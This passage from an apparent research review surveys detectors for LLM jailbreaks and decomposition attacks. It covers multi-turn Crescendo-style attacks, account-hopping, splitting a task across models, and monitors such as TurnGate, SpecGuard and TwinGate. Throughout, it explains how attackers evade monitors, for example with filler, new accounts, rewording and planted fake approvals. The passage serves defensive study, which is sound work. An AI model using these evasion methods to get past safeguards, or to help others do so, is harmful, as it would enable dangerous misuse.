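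A second detector targets new attacks. It starts with prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer, replaces the harmful question with ten others in turn, and counts the kinds of harmful answer a small model gives. If there are at least five, the surrounding text is probably a universal jailbreak. This detector caught 51% and 79% of the same automated attacks, but flagged 1% of innocent prompts. It tests for an effect that a universal jailbreak must have to be useful, so rewording alone doesn't help the attacker much.

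Neither result covers an adaptive attacker. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers used a single message and did not tailor it to the detector. Dalvi and colleagues had warned in 2004 that learning from gradual change does not solve the problem of an opponent who changes in response to the filter. Weekly retraining probably works well against jailbreaks that spread from user to user, but less well against someone who writes a new one and tests it the same day.

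### Why misuse is harder to stop than spam

Spam filters can work with higher error rates than misuse monitors because so much email is spam. Hao and colleagues put the share at about 95%. With 70% recall and a false positive rate of 0.2% per message, about one alarm in 6,650 would be false. At the same error rates, almost all of a misuse monitor's alarms would be false, because attackers are so rare among chatbot users.

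Email providers also rely on recipients to report spam that reaches them. Google's reputation scores depended heavily on these reports. When a chatbot gives an attacker a harmful answer, the attacker is the only person who receives it and is unlikely to report it. The service has to find its own mistakes, and a detector trained on its own classifications may keep repeating its errors.

The most important difference is volume. Graham estimated that at best 15 in a million recipients responded to spam. If a filter misses only 0.3% of spam, a spammer must send about 22 million messages to get one response. Filters can therefore work by making spam unprofitable, even though some always gets through. Providers and police can also target spammers' payments. In 2011, Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced purchases from spam advertisements and found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95%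 of the products they studied. Pressure on those banks could therefore hurt many spammers at once.

Unlike a spammer, someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chatbot has no business to disrupt. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of getting past the detector, 231 attempts would give the attacker an even chance of success. Remembering senders helps here, since few innocent users would have 230 requests refused. But the attacker could avoid being recognized by using a new four-cent account for every attempt, which would cost about $9 in total.

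An attacker who splits a task into ordinary questions leaves even less evidence to find. A botnet can send a little spam from each computer, but the whole campaign still has to reach millions of people, so a provider that pools enough mail has a chance of detecting it. An attacker who needs answers to twenty ordinary questions sends only twenty requests in total, however much traffic the service pools.

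Some misuse does require many requests. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write to thousands of victims has to keep sending requests, and loses money when the service blocks most of these requests or closes the accounts. Sender reputation and expensive accounts should work against that kind of attacker much as they do against spam.

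## Does reading the whole conversation catch a planned jailbreak?

A multi-turn jailbreak, which leads a model step by step to a forbidden answer, usually takes place in one conversation, so a monitor can read all of it without linking accounts or storing anything after the conversation ends. A stateful monitor will rarely have easier conditions.

### How well the attacks work

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, one of the best-known attacks, in 2024. It begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject, building on the model's own replies. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. For each of 200 harmful aims, the attacker could take up to ten turns and could back up and try something else up to ten times. It succeeded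 in all 149 runs that finished, and the other 51 crashed.

X-Teaming (2025) uses several AI agents that adapt the attack as replies arrive. The defence paper *TRACE* (2026) notes that the developers of such attacks now report near-perfect success against open and proprietary models. Attackers and defenders can also learn from past conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) estimates how much each turn contributed to a successful attack. Training a model on the earlier turns that set up the attack, as well as on the final harmful turn, made it harder to jailbreak.

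According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), people who attacked over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that kept the success rate of single-turn attacks below 10%. Some of this gap may come from extra attempts rather than from planning. If each message has a 5% chance of success, 24 independent attempts have a 71% chance of at least one success. A fair comparison would give both attackers the same number of messages.

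Repeated attempts leave a series of refusals that a monitor can detect, while a gradual approach may leave none. An attacker using an API can also hide refusals, because the attacker's own program supplies the conversation history and can omit refused attempts. A monitor that reads only that history will miss them.

### What a monitor can do with a dialogue

The simplest monitor rereads the conversation at every turn. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* gives a lightweight language model all the requests so far and has it judge them together. The test used 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, and the monitor stopped 93% of attacks. It also remained effective when the attacker mixed in many random tasks. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn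 Dialogues* (2025) instead trains a moderator on human-annotated conversations to warn the main model of danger. This cut attack success by 51.2%.

Rereading takes much more computation as a conversation grows, because language models compare every piece of text with every other piece. A conversation of 24 turns with 256 tokens (words or parts of words) each involves about 38 million comparisons in every layer of the model. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that makes fewer comparisons by first summarising each turn separately as a list of numbers. A second network compares the summaries and looks back at individual words where necessary. On 14,038 test conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 2.8% of innocent conversations. Claude Opus 4.7, a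 general-purpose model, caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%. But the detector reads only the latest 24 turns, so an attacker could push early turns out of view with filler.

A monitor can also keep a running judgement of the conversation. *THRD* (2026) combines the risk of each turn with a verdict on where the conversation is heading, and gives older turns less weight. It checks each reply only after the service has sent it, and uses the result at the next turn. This can stop an attack that needs more answers, but not one where the reply already contains everything the attacker wanted.

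*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) ends a conversation once a running score crosses a threshold. The defender chooses a target γ, such as 90%, for the share of attacks to stop before a harmful reply reaches the user, and collects n recorded attacks. The threshold is the least strict one that stops at least a fraction γ(n + 1)/n of the recordings in time, which is 55 out of 60 for a 90% target. This gives a statistical guarantee that the method will stop a new attack in time with a probability of at least 90%, provided the new attack comes from the same pool as the recordings.

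An adaptive attacker breaks that condition by deliberately choosing an attack that the recordings don't include. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar kinds of attack, the guarantee usually but not always held. The guarantee also doesn't limit false alarms, since a monitor that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. With the threshold set to halt 5% of innocent conversations, 3% to 13% of simulated attacks succeeded. Attacks based on prompts by human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) succeeded 20% to 47% of the time.

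Conf-Guard keeps a running score, but most of its classifiers judge only the current turn, and its measure of how unusual the text is also covers only that turn. A longer conversation gives a monitor that judges turns separately more chances to stop the attacker, but the monitor does not combine evidence from different turns.

SpecGuard does combine evidence, using explicit rules about order. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, reduce each turn to 15 possible facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful aim and whether the model has given procedural detail. Ten rules then define forbidden patterns. Four concern a single turn, and six have the form

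F(H ∧ X G)

Here F means "at some point", ∧ means "and", and X means "in the next turn". The rule matches if H is true in one turn and G is true in the next. In the launch-date example, H might be "the employee asks for the date" and G might be "the chatbot reveals when an event tied to the launch will happen". Every rule requires the model to have given real help, so a suspicious question alone never triggers an alarm. The monitor only needs to remember whether H was true in the last turn and whether a match has already occurred.

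Across three collections totaling 10,075 dialogues, SpecGuard caught 91% to 98% of attacks and flagged 3% to 11% of innocent dialogues. A reviewer can see which rule and turns caused an alarm. But SpecGuard finds its facts with 52 fixed text-matching patterns, and an attacker who knew them could look for wording that none of them covers.

### Blocking the reply that completes the task

A monitor that reads only questions can't detect how much the attacker has learned. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore built TurnGate, which reads each reply before the user sees it, along with the user's latest question and the earlier dialogue. TurnGate then either lets the reply through or replaces it with a refusal.

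The aim is to block at the closure turn, the first turn at which the conversation would contain enough for a capable person to carry out the harmful task:

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(xₜ, g) = 1

xₜ is TurnGate's full input at turn t, g is the harmful goal, and Suff is 1 if the information is sufficient for that goal. TurnGate is not given g, so it has to detect the closure turn from the dialogue.

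Suppose the answers about factory shifts and freight leave four possible launch weeks, and an exact answer about advertising would leave only one. The advertising question is then the closure turn. But if the chatbot was about to reply only that advertising usually starts before a launch, TurnGate should allow it, even though the question is the same.

To create training examples, Shen and colleagues had an attack program pursue 400 harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity. The program based each question on the last answer and backtracked when a route failed. After each turn, a language model judged whether the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. A different model then checked that the information was sufficient at the turn the first model had marked but not one turn earlier.

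The same program also simulated innocent users. It started from 400 harmless questions that shared technical vocabulary with harmful ones, and continued each conversation until it had a full answer. With 20 conversations per starting point, this produced 8,000 attacks and 8,000 innocent conversations. The innocent conversations are much harder for a monitor to tell from attacks than ordinary traffic is. They are easier than requests for the same information as the attackers want but for a benign purpose, because the simulated innocent users want different information.

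TurnGate is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the correct decision for each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for letting earlier replies through and blocking at the closure turn. They penalized it for missing the closure turn, blocking an innocent conversation, or blocking too early. The penalty for blocking too early was smaller the closer the block was to the closure turn.

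They held back 15% of the starting points for testing:

| Monitor | Innocent conversations blocked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, an off-the-shelf classifier | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Sequential monitor, using GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Small model trained on whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 8.9% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 16.0% | 37.9% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 17.7% |

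Reinforcement learning halved the number of missed attacks with almost no increase in false positives. TurnGate stopped about 41% of attacks at exactly the closure turn and another 41% before it. The sequential monitor did much worse here than its 93% result elsewhere. In this test, it had to distinguish attackers from innocent users asking about similar subjects, and it could not see the replies.

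Separate versions of TurnGate for each subject did better, blocking 2.6% of innocent chemistry conversations and 7.1% of innocent cybersecurity ones. But when Shen and colleagues tested each version on the other subject, it missed 41% to 50% of attacks. A service would probably need training examples for every kind of misuse it is meant to stop.

### The same detector with and without history

Comparing different monitors doesn't reveal how much comes from memory, because they also differ in size and training. A better test gives the same detector more or less of the conversation. Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, did this with a detector that turns text into a list of numbers and checks whether it lies closer to known harmful or known innocent examples. They replayed 896 conversations and counted one as flagged if the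 detector objected at any turn:

| What the detector read | Accuracy | Innocent conversations flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current user message | 77.2% | 51.2% | 6.3% |
| All user messages so far | 89.3% | 22.0% | 4.2% |

Adding the conversation history reduced both missed attacks and false alarms, so the detector did not improve simply by becoming stricter or more lenient. But the test conditions favoured using history. The attacks spread coded instructions over several messages, and each piece meant little without the rest. Qiu and Li had also set the threshold on complete prompts, so single messages looked unlike the text they had tuned the detector for. A second detector in the same study flagged every conversation, with or without history.

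SpecGuard allows a cleaner comparison, because Li, Chen and colleagues tested it with and without the six rules that link neighbouring turns while keeping the extracted facts the same. Adding these rules to the four single-turn ones raised recall by 1, 9 and 11 percentage points on the three collections, and raised false positives by less than one point on each. This may understate the value of memory, because some of the facts used by the single-turn rules already summarise earlier turns.

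How a detector combines turns can matter as much as how many it reads. A plain average of the turn summaries gives a harmless greeting the same weight as the request that completes an attack. When Hu and colleagues used this average in place of the network that compares turns, recall fell from 92.1% to 75.6% and false positives rose from 2.8% to 4.6%.

### When more history makes detection worse

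Conf-Guard tested a small version of Llama Guard 3 that judged each reply either alone or with the conversation so far. Both setups were adjusted to halt 5% of innocent conversations. On five of the six collections, more attacks succeeded when the model saw the earlier conversation. On one, the success rate rose from 23% to 61%.

Sheta and colleagues found a similar problem with GradSafe, a detector designed for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it begin its reply with "Sure". Harmful requests tend to call for similar changes, so GradSafe measures how closely the changes for a new request match that pattern. Sheta and colleagues tested it on 537 jailbreaks written by people and 2,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs.

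The performance measure was the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random innocent conversation, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. GradSafe reached 0.81 when it scored each message separately and kept the highest score, 0.76 when it read three messages at a time, and 0.74 when it read all the user's messages together. The drop was largest in conversations with seven or more user messages, from 0.86 to 0.74. At a 10% false positive rate, reading all the messages together lowered the share of attacks it caught from 51% to 32%.

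Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless text pulls the combined score away from the harmful pattern. An attacker who pads a conversation with recipes benefits from the same effect. But on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, reading everything worked best, although no setting did much better than guessing.

GradSafe did even worse against the automated Crescendo attacks. It was no better than guessing on single messages, and when it read three at a time, successful attacks usually scored lower than innocent conversations. The attacker's messages were polite and formal, and the harmful material appeared in the model's replies, which GradSafe never reads.

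The study also shows that testing on artificial innocent conversations can understate false alarms. When GradSafe read three messages at a time, it flagged 9% of innocent conversations that a language model had written about subjects such as cooking and travel. With the same threshold, it flagged 91% of real innocent conversations.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and replies for harmful material. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. In the original 2025 system, one classifier read the prompt and another read the reply as the model wrote it. The second classifier could not see the prompt, so attackers could get the model to disguise its reply in terms that only made sense to someone who had read the prompt.

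In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the conversation as the model writes it. They tuned both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then had people attack them, looking for one method that would get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

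The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 to the new one. Cunningham and colleagues report this as a 2.2-fold drop in vulnerabilities per query, although these counts give 2.1. With so few vulnerabilities, luck could explain much of the difference. If both systems were equally weak, there would be about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities in the new one. The new classifier also used a larger model to judge replies, which made it cost about 50% more to run, so context may not explain the whole improvement.

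A later version makes the result more convincing. It screens all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute and sends about 10% to a stronger one. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the first exchange classifier. The final system also uses the main model's internal activity as evidence. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 system. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got all eight questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

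These classifiers have an advantage over the launch-date chatbot because somebody who wants instructions for making a weapon needs the model to write them at some point, even if they are disguised. The employee, by contrast, needs only three ordinary answers, none of which breaks a rule.

### Recorded attacks and live attackers

Most of these tests replayed finished conversations. The attackers in them may have adapted to the model they were talking to, but they never learned what the monitor would block:

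| Monitor | Test data | Main comparison | Innocent conversations flagged | Did the attacker respond to the monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential monitor | 4,634 tasks and their split versions | Other language models as monitors | 35% in Shen and colleagues' retest | Partly: random tasks and automated attacks |
| Hierarchical detector (Hu and colleagues) | 14,038 conversations | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8% | No, fixed replay |
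| Conf-Guard | Simulated attacks and human-written prompts | Existing classifiers | Set at 5% | No, recorded attacks |
| SpecGuard | 10,075 dialogues | Rules with and without links between turns | 2.8% to 10.7% | No, fixed replay |
| Qiu and Li's detector | 896 conversations | With and without history | 22.0% with history, 51.2% without | No, fixed replay |
| GradSafe | 537 attacks and 2,000 real conversations | Different amounts of history | Set at 10% | No, recorded attacks |
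| TurnGate | 16,000 conversations, 15% for testing | Other monitors and training methods | 16.6% | Yes, in a separate live test |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 attack queries | Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Set at 0.1% of WildChat | Yes, human attackers |

Replaying a finished conversation can't show what an attacker would try after a block. Hu and colleagues leave robustness against adaptive attacks to future work. Li, Chen and colleagues assume an adaptive attacker in their threat model, but their benchmark dialogues were already complete. SpecGuard's 91% to 98% recall therefore can't be compared directly with TurnGate's results against an attacker who could respond.

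In TurnGate's live test, the attack program received each refusal and could return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another route. It succeeded for 26% of harmful goals after one round of five attempts and just under 68% after five rounds. If the rounds had been independent, the success rate would have reached 78%, so most of the increase could come from having more tries. Shen and colleagues had also used this program to create TurnGate's training data. An attacker designed to exploit TurnGate's mistakes might do better.

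TurnGate evaluated each new route using only the messages on that route, so attempts it had blocked elsewhere did not count against the attacker. Reading one conversation thoroughly doesn't solve this. A monitor would have to keep a record of the blocked attempts after the attacker abandoned them, and recognise the same attacker in a new conversation or under another account.

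## Can a monitor follow one task across sessions and accounts?

An attacker who splits a task into acceptable requests can send each one in a new conversation, so a monitor that reads one conversation at a time never has all the requests. To judge the requests together, a service must first work out which conversations belong to the same task. The theory of decomposition attacks explains why the easier defense, making sure that no single answer helps an attacker much, doesn't work.

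### Harmless answers that add up

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe a forbidden text w as a set of permitted parts e₁, …, eₙ put together according to a structure S:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ)

The attacker asks for each part in a separate conversation. A filter that checks one part has no access to the others or to S, which may exist only in the attacker's head. Isaac Asimov used the same loophole in his fiction, where several robots each perform a step that seems innocent and together poison a human. Stricter rules about single outputs don't close this loophole. In principle, a model allowed to reply only "yes" or "no" could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time.

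In practice, an attacker who splits up a task has to know its structure and which parts to ask for. Every forbidden text consists of permitted letters, but someone who knew which letters to request, and in what order, would already have the text. Splitting the task therefore helps only when the parts contain something the attacker doesn't know.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much the attacker learns. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of p₀ before the attack and p₁ after it, the leakage is

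p₁ log(p₁/p₀)

Suppose the employee who wants the launch date starts with 52 equally likely weeks, so p₀ is 1/52. If the answers about factory shifts and freight leave four possible weeks, p₁ is 1/4 and the leakage is 0.25 × log 13 = 0.64. If an answer about advertising then identifies the week, p₁ rises to 1 and the leakage to log 52 = 3.95. The last answer accounts for most of the leakage, although it is no more secret than the other two.

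Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most ε on average, k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. A service that cannot limit k must therefore make ε very small. It can do this by randomly replacing some answers with blanks. Suppose the most revealing answer would leak 0.5, and the service wants 50 answers to leak no more than 1 in total. Ignoring the extra term, each answer may leak 0.02, so the service can answer only 4% of the questions. Innocent users who ask those questions also get blanks 96% of the time. Glukhov and colleagues show that any method of limiting leakage similarly makes answers less useful to innocent users who want to know nearly the same thing as the attacker.

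They also tested decomposition on questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model, Mistral 7B, sent pieces of each question to a larger model with filters on its inputs and outputs. On the biology questions, decomposition had an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak that used the same small model. The filters raised an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak.

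Some pieces of a task are plainly harmful however the attacker words them. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can give those pieces to a weak model that doesn't refuse, and send a stronger model only the difficult, harmless ones. In the main test, the attacker sought working code with a deliberate security flaw in 300 cases. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused, and Llama 2 70B succeeded at most 3% of the time because it wasn't good enough. Together they succeeded 43% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. The gain was smaller for weak models that could already do some of the work, such as Mistral 7B, which went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus. The strong model wrote only ordinary code in all these cases, so even a perfect filter on its answers would have blocked nothing.

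### What the strong model adds

These experiments provide less evidence about defences, because later models answer many of the same questions without being tricked. In their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues found that two versions of Claude answered over 99.9% of the questions in the collection Glukhov and colleagues had used. Splitting such questions only made the answers worse.

Their Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) uses harder questions that safeguarded models refuse. The attacker has an unrestricted weak model and access to a strong, safeguarded one, and wants to complete a harmful task T without getting caught. The defender can link all of an account's requests, across conversations, and blocks the account after flagging it. Brown and colleagues measure the strong model's contribution as misuse uplift:

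Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. A question entered the benchmark only if weak models usually got it wrong, a safeguarded model refused it, and several unrestricted strong models agreed on the answer. About 1% of candidate questions passed, leaving 50 on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

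Each attack could call the strong model 12 times per biology question. GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1% of the questions when asked directly, 19% under the best jailbreak, and 51% under decomposition. The questions are multiple-choice, so guessing would get about a quarter right. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decomposition did about as well as the best jailbreak (66% versus 67%).

Uplift also depends on how good the attacker's own model is. The large open model Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions with or without help from GPT-5. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% alone to 71% with help, partly because its own refusals lowered the first score. As open models improve, attackers need a safeguarded model for fewer tasks, so monitoring that model prevents less misuse.

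### Two ways to remember an account

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3 on single requests. Its AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random innocent one, was 0.71 for jailbreaks and 0.60 for pieces of decomposed tasks. Training the classifier on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

In a comparison of the rolling window with the buffer that keeps an account's most suspicious requests, each held about 30 requests. The window worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful, but when only one in 400 was, it contained no harmful request 93% of the time.

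Filler can push a harmful request out of the buffer only if the filler scores higher. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is an attacker.

As a rough estimate, if scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.76 means that harmful requests score one standard deviation higher than innocent ones on average. If an attacker then spreads 10 harmful requests among 300 innocent ones, the window holds about one harmful request at a time and the buffer holds between three and four. With 3,000 innocent requests, the window holds a harmful request only about a tenth of the time, while the buffer still holds about one. The buffer therefore forces the attacker to use more padding, but a program that can write 3,000 innocent requests still hides most of the attack.

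In the experiment, the benefit of the buffer depended on the model that read it. AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 for the specially trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model. Brown and colleagues also measured what share of alarms were genuine when the monitors caught 90% of attacks:

| Harmful share of the attacker's requests | Genuine alarms, single requests | Genuine alarms, buffer |
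|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

More than four in five of the buffer's alarms were false at every level of dilution. Its steady results also look better than they are. Filler makes harmful requests rarer, which hurts a monitor that counts requests, but it doesn't change the share of users who are attackers. The histories in the main test had at most 400 requests. If the diluted histories did too, most attackers in the last row had sent no harmful requests, so the 17.4% probably reflects the share of attackers in the test rather than the buffer's ability to detect them.

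### Keeping a checklist

An attacker could also push the other pieces out of the buffer by filling it with near-copies of one suspicious request. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a monitor that keeps a compressed selection of a user's history, and found that both filler and duplicates made it worse at recognising attacks. They propose recording what the user has obtained instead of how suspicious the requests were.

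Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, Magnet uses the model's answers and the results of any tools it used to mark which components the user received on a permanent checklist for that user. It raises an alarm when the checklist contains a large enough share of any attack's components. For the launch date, the checklist might have boxes for factory, freight and advertising dates. Asking about freight 50 times ticks only one box, and asking about recipes ticks none, so repeated or unrelated questions can't hide the other ticked boxes.

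Because ticks are never removed, innocent users slowly fill in their checklists too. Suppose an office worker has a 2% chance each month of ticking each of the three boxes, independently. The chance of having all three ticked is less than one in 100,000 after a month but about 6% after two years. Deleting old ticks would prevent this, but it would also let a patient attacker start again. The checklist also covers only attacks that the experts thought of.

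Isak and Dressman measured how much attackers gain by using separate sessions. They gave nine models the same pieces of two harmful tasks in three ways, for 1,080 runs. The attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each had its own session. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became no more vulnerable. Magnet still links sessions by user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume the attacker doesn't switch accounts.

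### Grouping requests from different accounts

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in 2026 looks for related requests across accounts. To test it, they built an attack in which a weak model directs several copies of a stronger one, GPT-5.2. Each copy sees only one narrow piece of a cybersecurity task, presented as ordinary engineering work. On ten hard tasks from security competitions, the weak model solved none alone and 37% to 40% with GPT-5.2's help. A stronger open model, GLM-5, solved 90% both alone and when it delegated disguised pieces, so using the monitored service did not improve its results.

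The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model turns them into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar texts.
3. The monitor compares this list with the centre of every existing cluster and adds the request to the nearest one. If none is near enough, it starts a new cluster.
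4. The cluster stores the request, removes duplicates and sorts its entries by suspicion.
5. If the request scores high, or the cluster's highest scores add up to enough, a language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to refuse it. Otherwise the service answers.

Comparing a request with cluster centres is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation, and the last step, which takes a lot of compute, rarely runs. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor.

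Suppose the monitor adds a cluster's five highest scores and calls the language model when the total passes 2.5. Five requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.55, add up to 2.75 and trigger a review, although a filter that refuses only requests scoring above 0.8 would let all five through. Innocent requests in the cluster can't lower this total, but they can raise it, because the five highest scores among 10,000 innocent requests will usually be higher than those among 100. Busy subjects therefore probably trigger reviews more often, and the language model has to sort out the false alarms.

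None of this helps with the launch-date questions, which would all score close to zero.

Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks with 10 or 100 times as many innocent conversations, with these results:

| Innocent traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
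| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

When set to catch 85% of campaigns, a monitor that read across accounts interrupted half as many innocent conversations as an ordinary monitor. It also caught attacks sooner. In the slowest cases, the attacker took about 25 harmful steps before a refusal, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor, but the two monitors had different false positive rates in that comparison.

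Brown and colleagues found that the advantage narrows as the volume of innocent traffic becomes very large. Even in their larger test, about one conversation in 100 belonged to an attack, which is probably a far higher share than a real service would see. The innocent conversations came mainly from coding and web-browsing agents. If few of them involved security work, the false positive rates are weak evidence of how often the monitor would flag benign requests that resemble attacks, such as a security engineer's.

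### Two months of attacks

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike real attackers, they could see the suspicion scores and the cluster each request had joined on a dashboard, and they could clear the monitor's memory and start again.

They found two main weaknesses. Attackers could spread the pieces of one attack over several neighbouring clusters by changing names and vocabulary, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long, which led to more false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by matching each request with a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest one, removing duplicates, and showing the language model only the most suspicious entries.

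The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed for. Attackers who found a promising jailbreak tried variants of it in new sessions and under new user IDs, and these variants ended up in the same clusters. The more related material the monitor had from other sessions, the more often it flagged a harmful request. Extra material within one conversation helped only up to a few thousand words. In another kind of attack, people planted fake approvals and classifier results to mislead the language model that reads the clusters. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions (82%).

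This suggests that changing accounts protects an attacker who reuses material less than it seems to. But jailbreakers reuse text mainly to save effort, and could write something new for each account if they were willing to do more work. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor "does not solve distributed misuse", since an attacker who works hard enough at disguise, or has a strong jailbreak, can still complete part of a task. They don't report how often the red-teamers beat the final version at a fixed false positive rate, so it is hard to judge how large this weakness is.

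### Grouping requests by purpose

General embeddings group texts mostly by subject, and the pieces of one task may be about quite different subjects. *TwinGate* describes a monitor that tries to group requests by purpose, using no account data. Its developers trained an encoder on harmful tasks that other models had split into pieces. For each piece i, training reduces the average, over the other pieces p of the same task, of

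−log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ)]

Here z is the code for a request, the sum covers all the other requests in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The expression gets smaller when pieces of the same task have similar codes and other requests have different ones. Innocent requests appear only in the sum, so training pushes their codes away from those of harmful tasks without pulling the innocent ones together. The developers also included each original forbidden request. Two pieces may have little in common, but both are related to the request they came from, which draws their codes together.

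A second encoder, which the developers left unchanged, represents a request's literal meaning. TwinGate first uses this encoder to look for an earlier request with almost the same meaning as the new one. If it finds one, the new request gets the same verdict, so an innocent question that thousands of people ask keeps getting through. Otherwise, TwinGate uses the trained encoder to look for an earlier request with a similar purpose, and refuses the new one if it finds a close enough match.

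The first piece of an attack normally gets through because there is no earlier piece to match it against. In one test, the first refusal came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two or three matches would reduce the risk of a coincidental match, but requiring three lowered the share of attacks caught from 77% to 51%.

The full dataset had 3.62 million requests, including pieces of about 8,700 harmful tasks and 250,000 innocent ones. Tested on tasks it had not seen in training, TwinGate refused at least one piece of over 76% of the harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2% per request. A monitor that reads a window of recent traffic needed a false positive rate above 10% to catch a similar share. TwinGate can handle more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics cards.

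TwinGate's developers then tested it against an attack program that adapts its questions to the answers it receives. The program succeeded 99% of the time with no defence and 9% of the time against TwinGate. Rewording every piece with another model raised the success rate to 16%. An attacker with a full copy of the trained encoder reached 18% by adding text calculated to move each request's code away from those already blocked. Extra attempts didn't help, because each failed attempt stayed in the store and later requests were compared with it.

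*TwinGate* proves a limit on how many pieces of an attack can evade detection, because their codes must be at least an angle r apart and all fit within the region for one harmful purpose, which has angular radius R. The limit is (2R/r)ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions in which the codes can vary. Even if R equals r, the limit is 1,024 pieces when d is 10, far more than most attacks need, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

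Patient attackers can wait until the monitor no longer stores their earlier requests. One 40-gigabyte graphics card holds about 6 million of TwinGate's codes, which is an hour of traffic at 1,700 requests a second. TwinGate merges similar old entries to cover a longer period. It worked nearly as well when the store had room for only a quarter of the traffic, even with the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, but much worse when it had room for only a tenth. At 1,700 requests a second, a store with room for a quarter of the traffic would need about six times as much memory to cover a full day, and about 180 times as much to cover 30 days.

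A more basic difficulty is that TwinGate needs only one match to refuse a request. If a logistics clerk asks about freight and an advertising buyer then asks about bookings for the same product, TwinGate receives the same two requests an attacker would send. Its benign test data came mostly from general instruction datasets, which probably contain few such pairs. Sun and colleagues, two of whom had also built TwinGate, retested adapted versions of it and the clustering monitor under strict limits on refusing matched benign requests, and found that both blocked almost nothing.

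## What if accounts cannot be linked and blocked requests can be retried?

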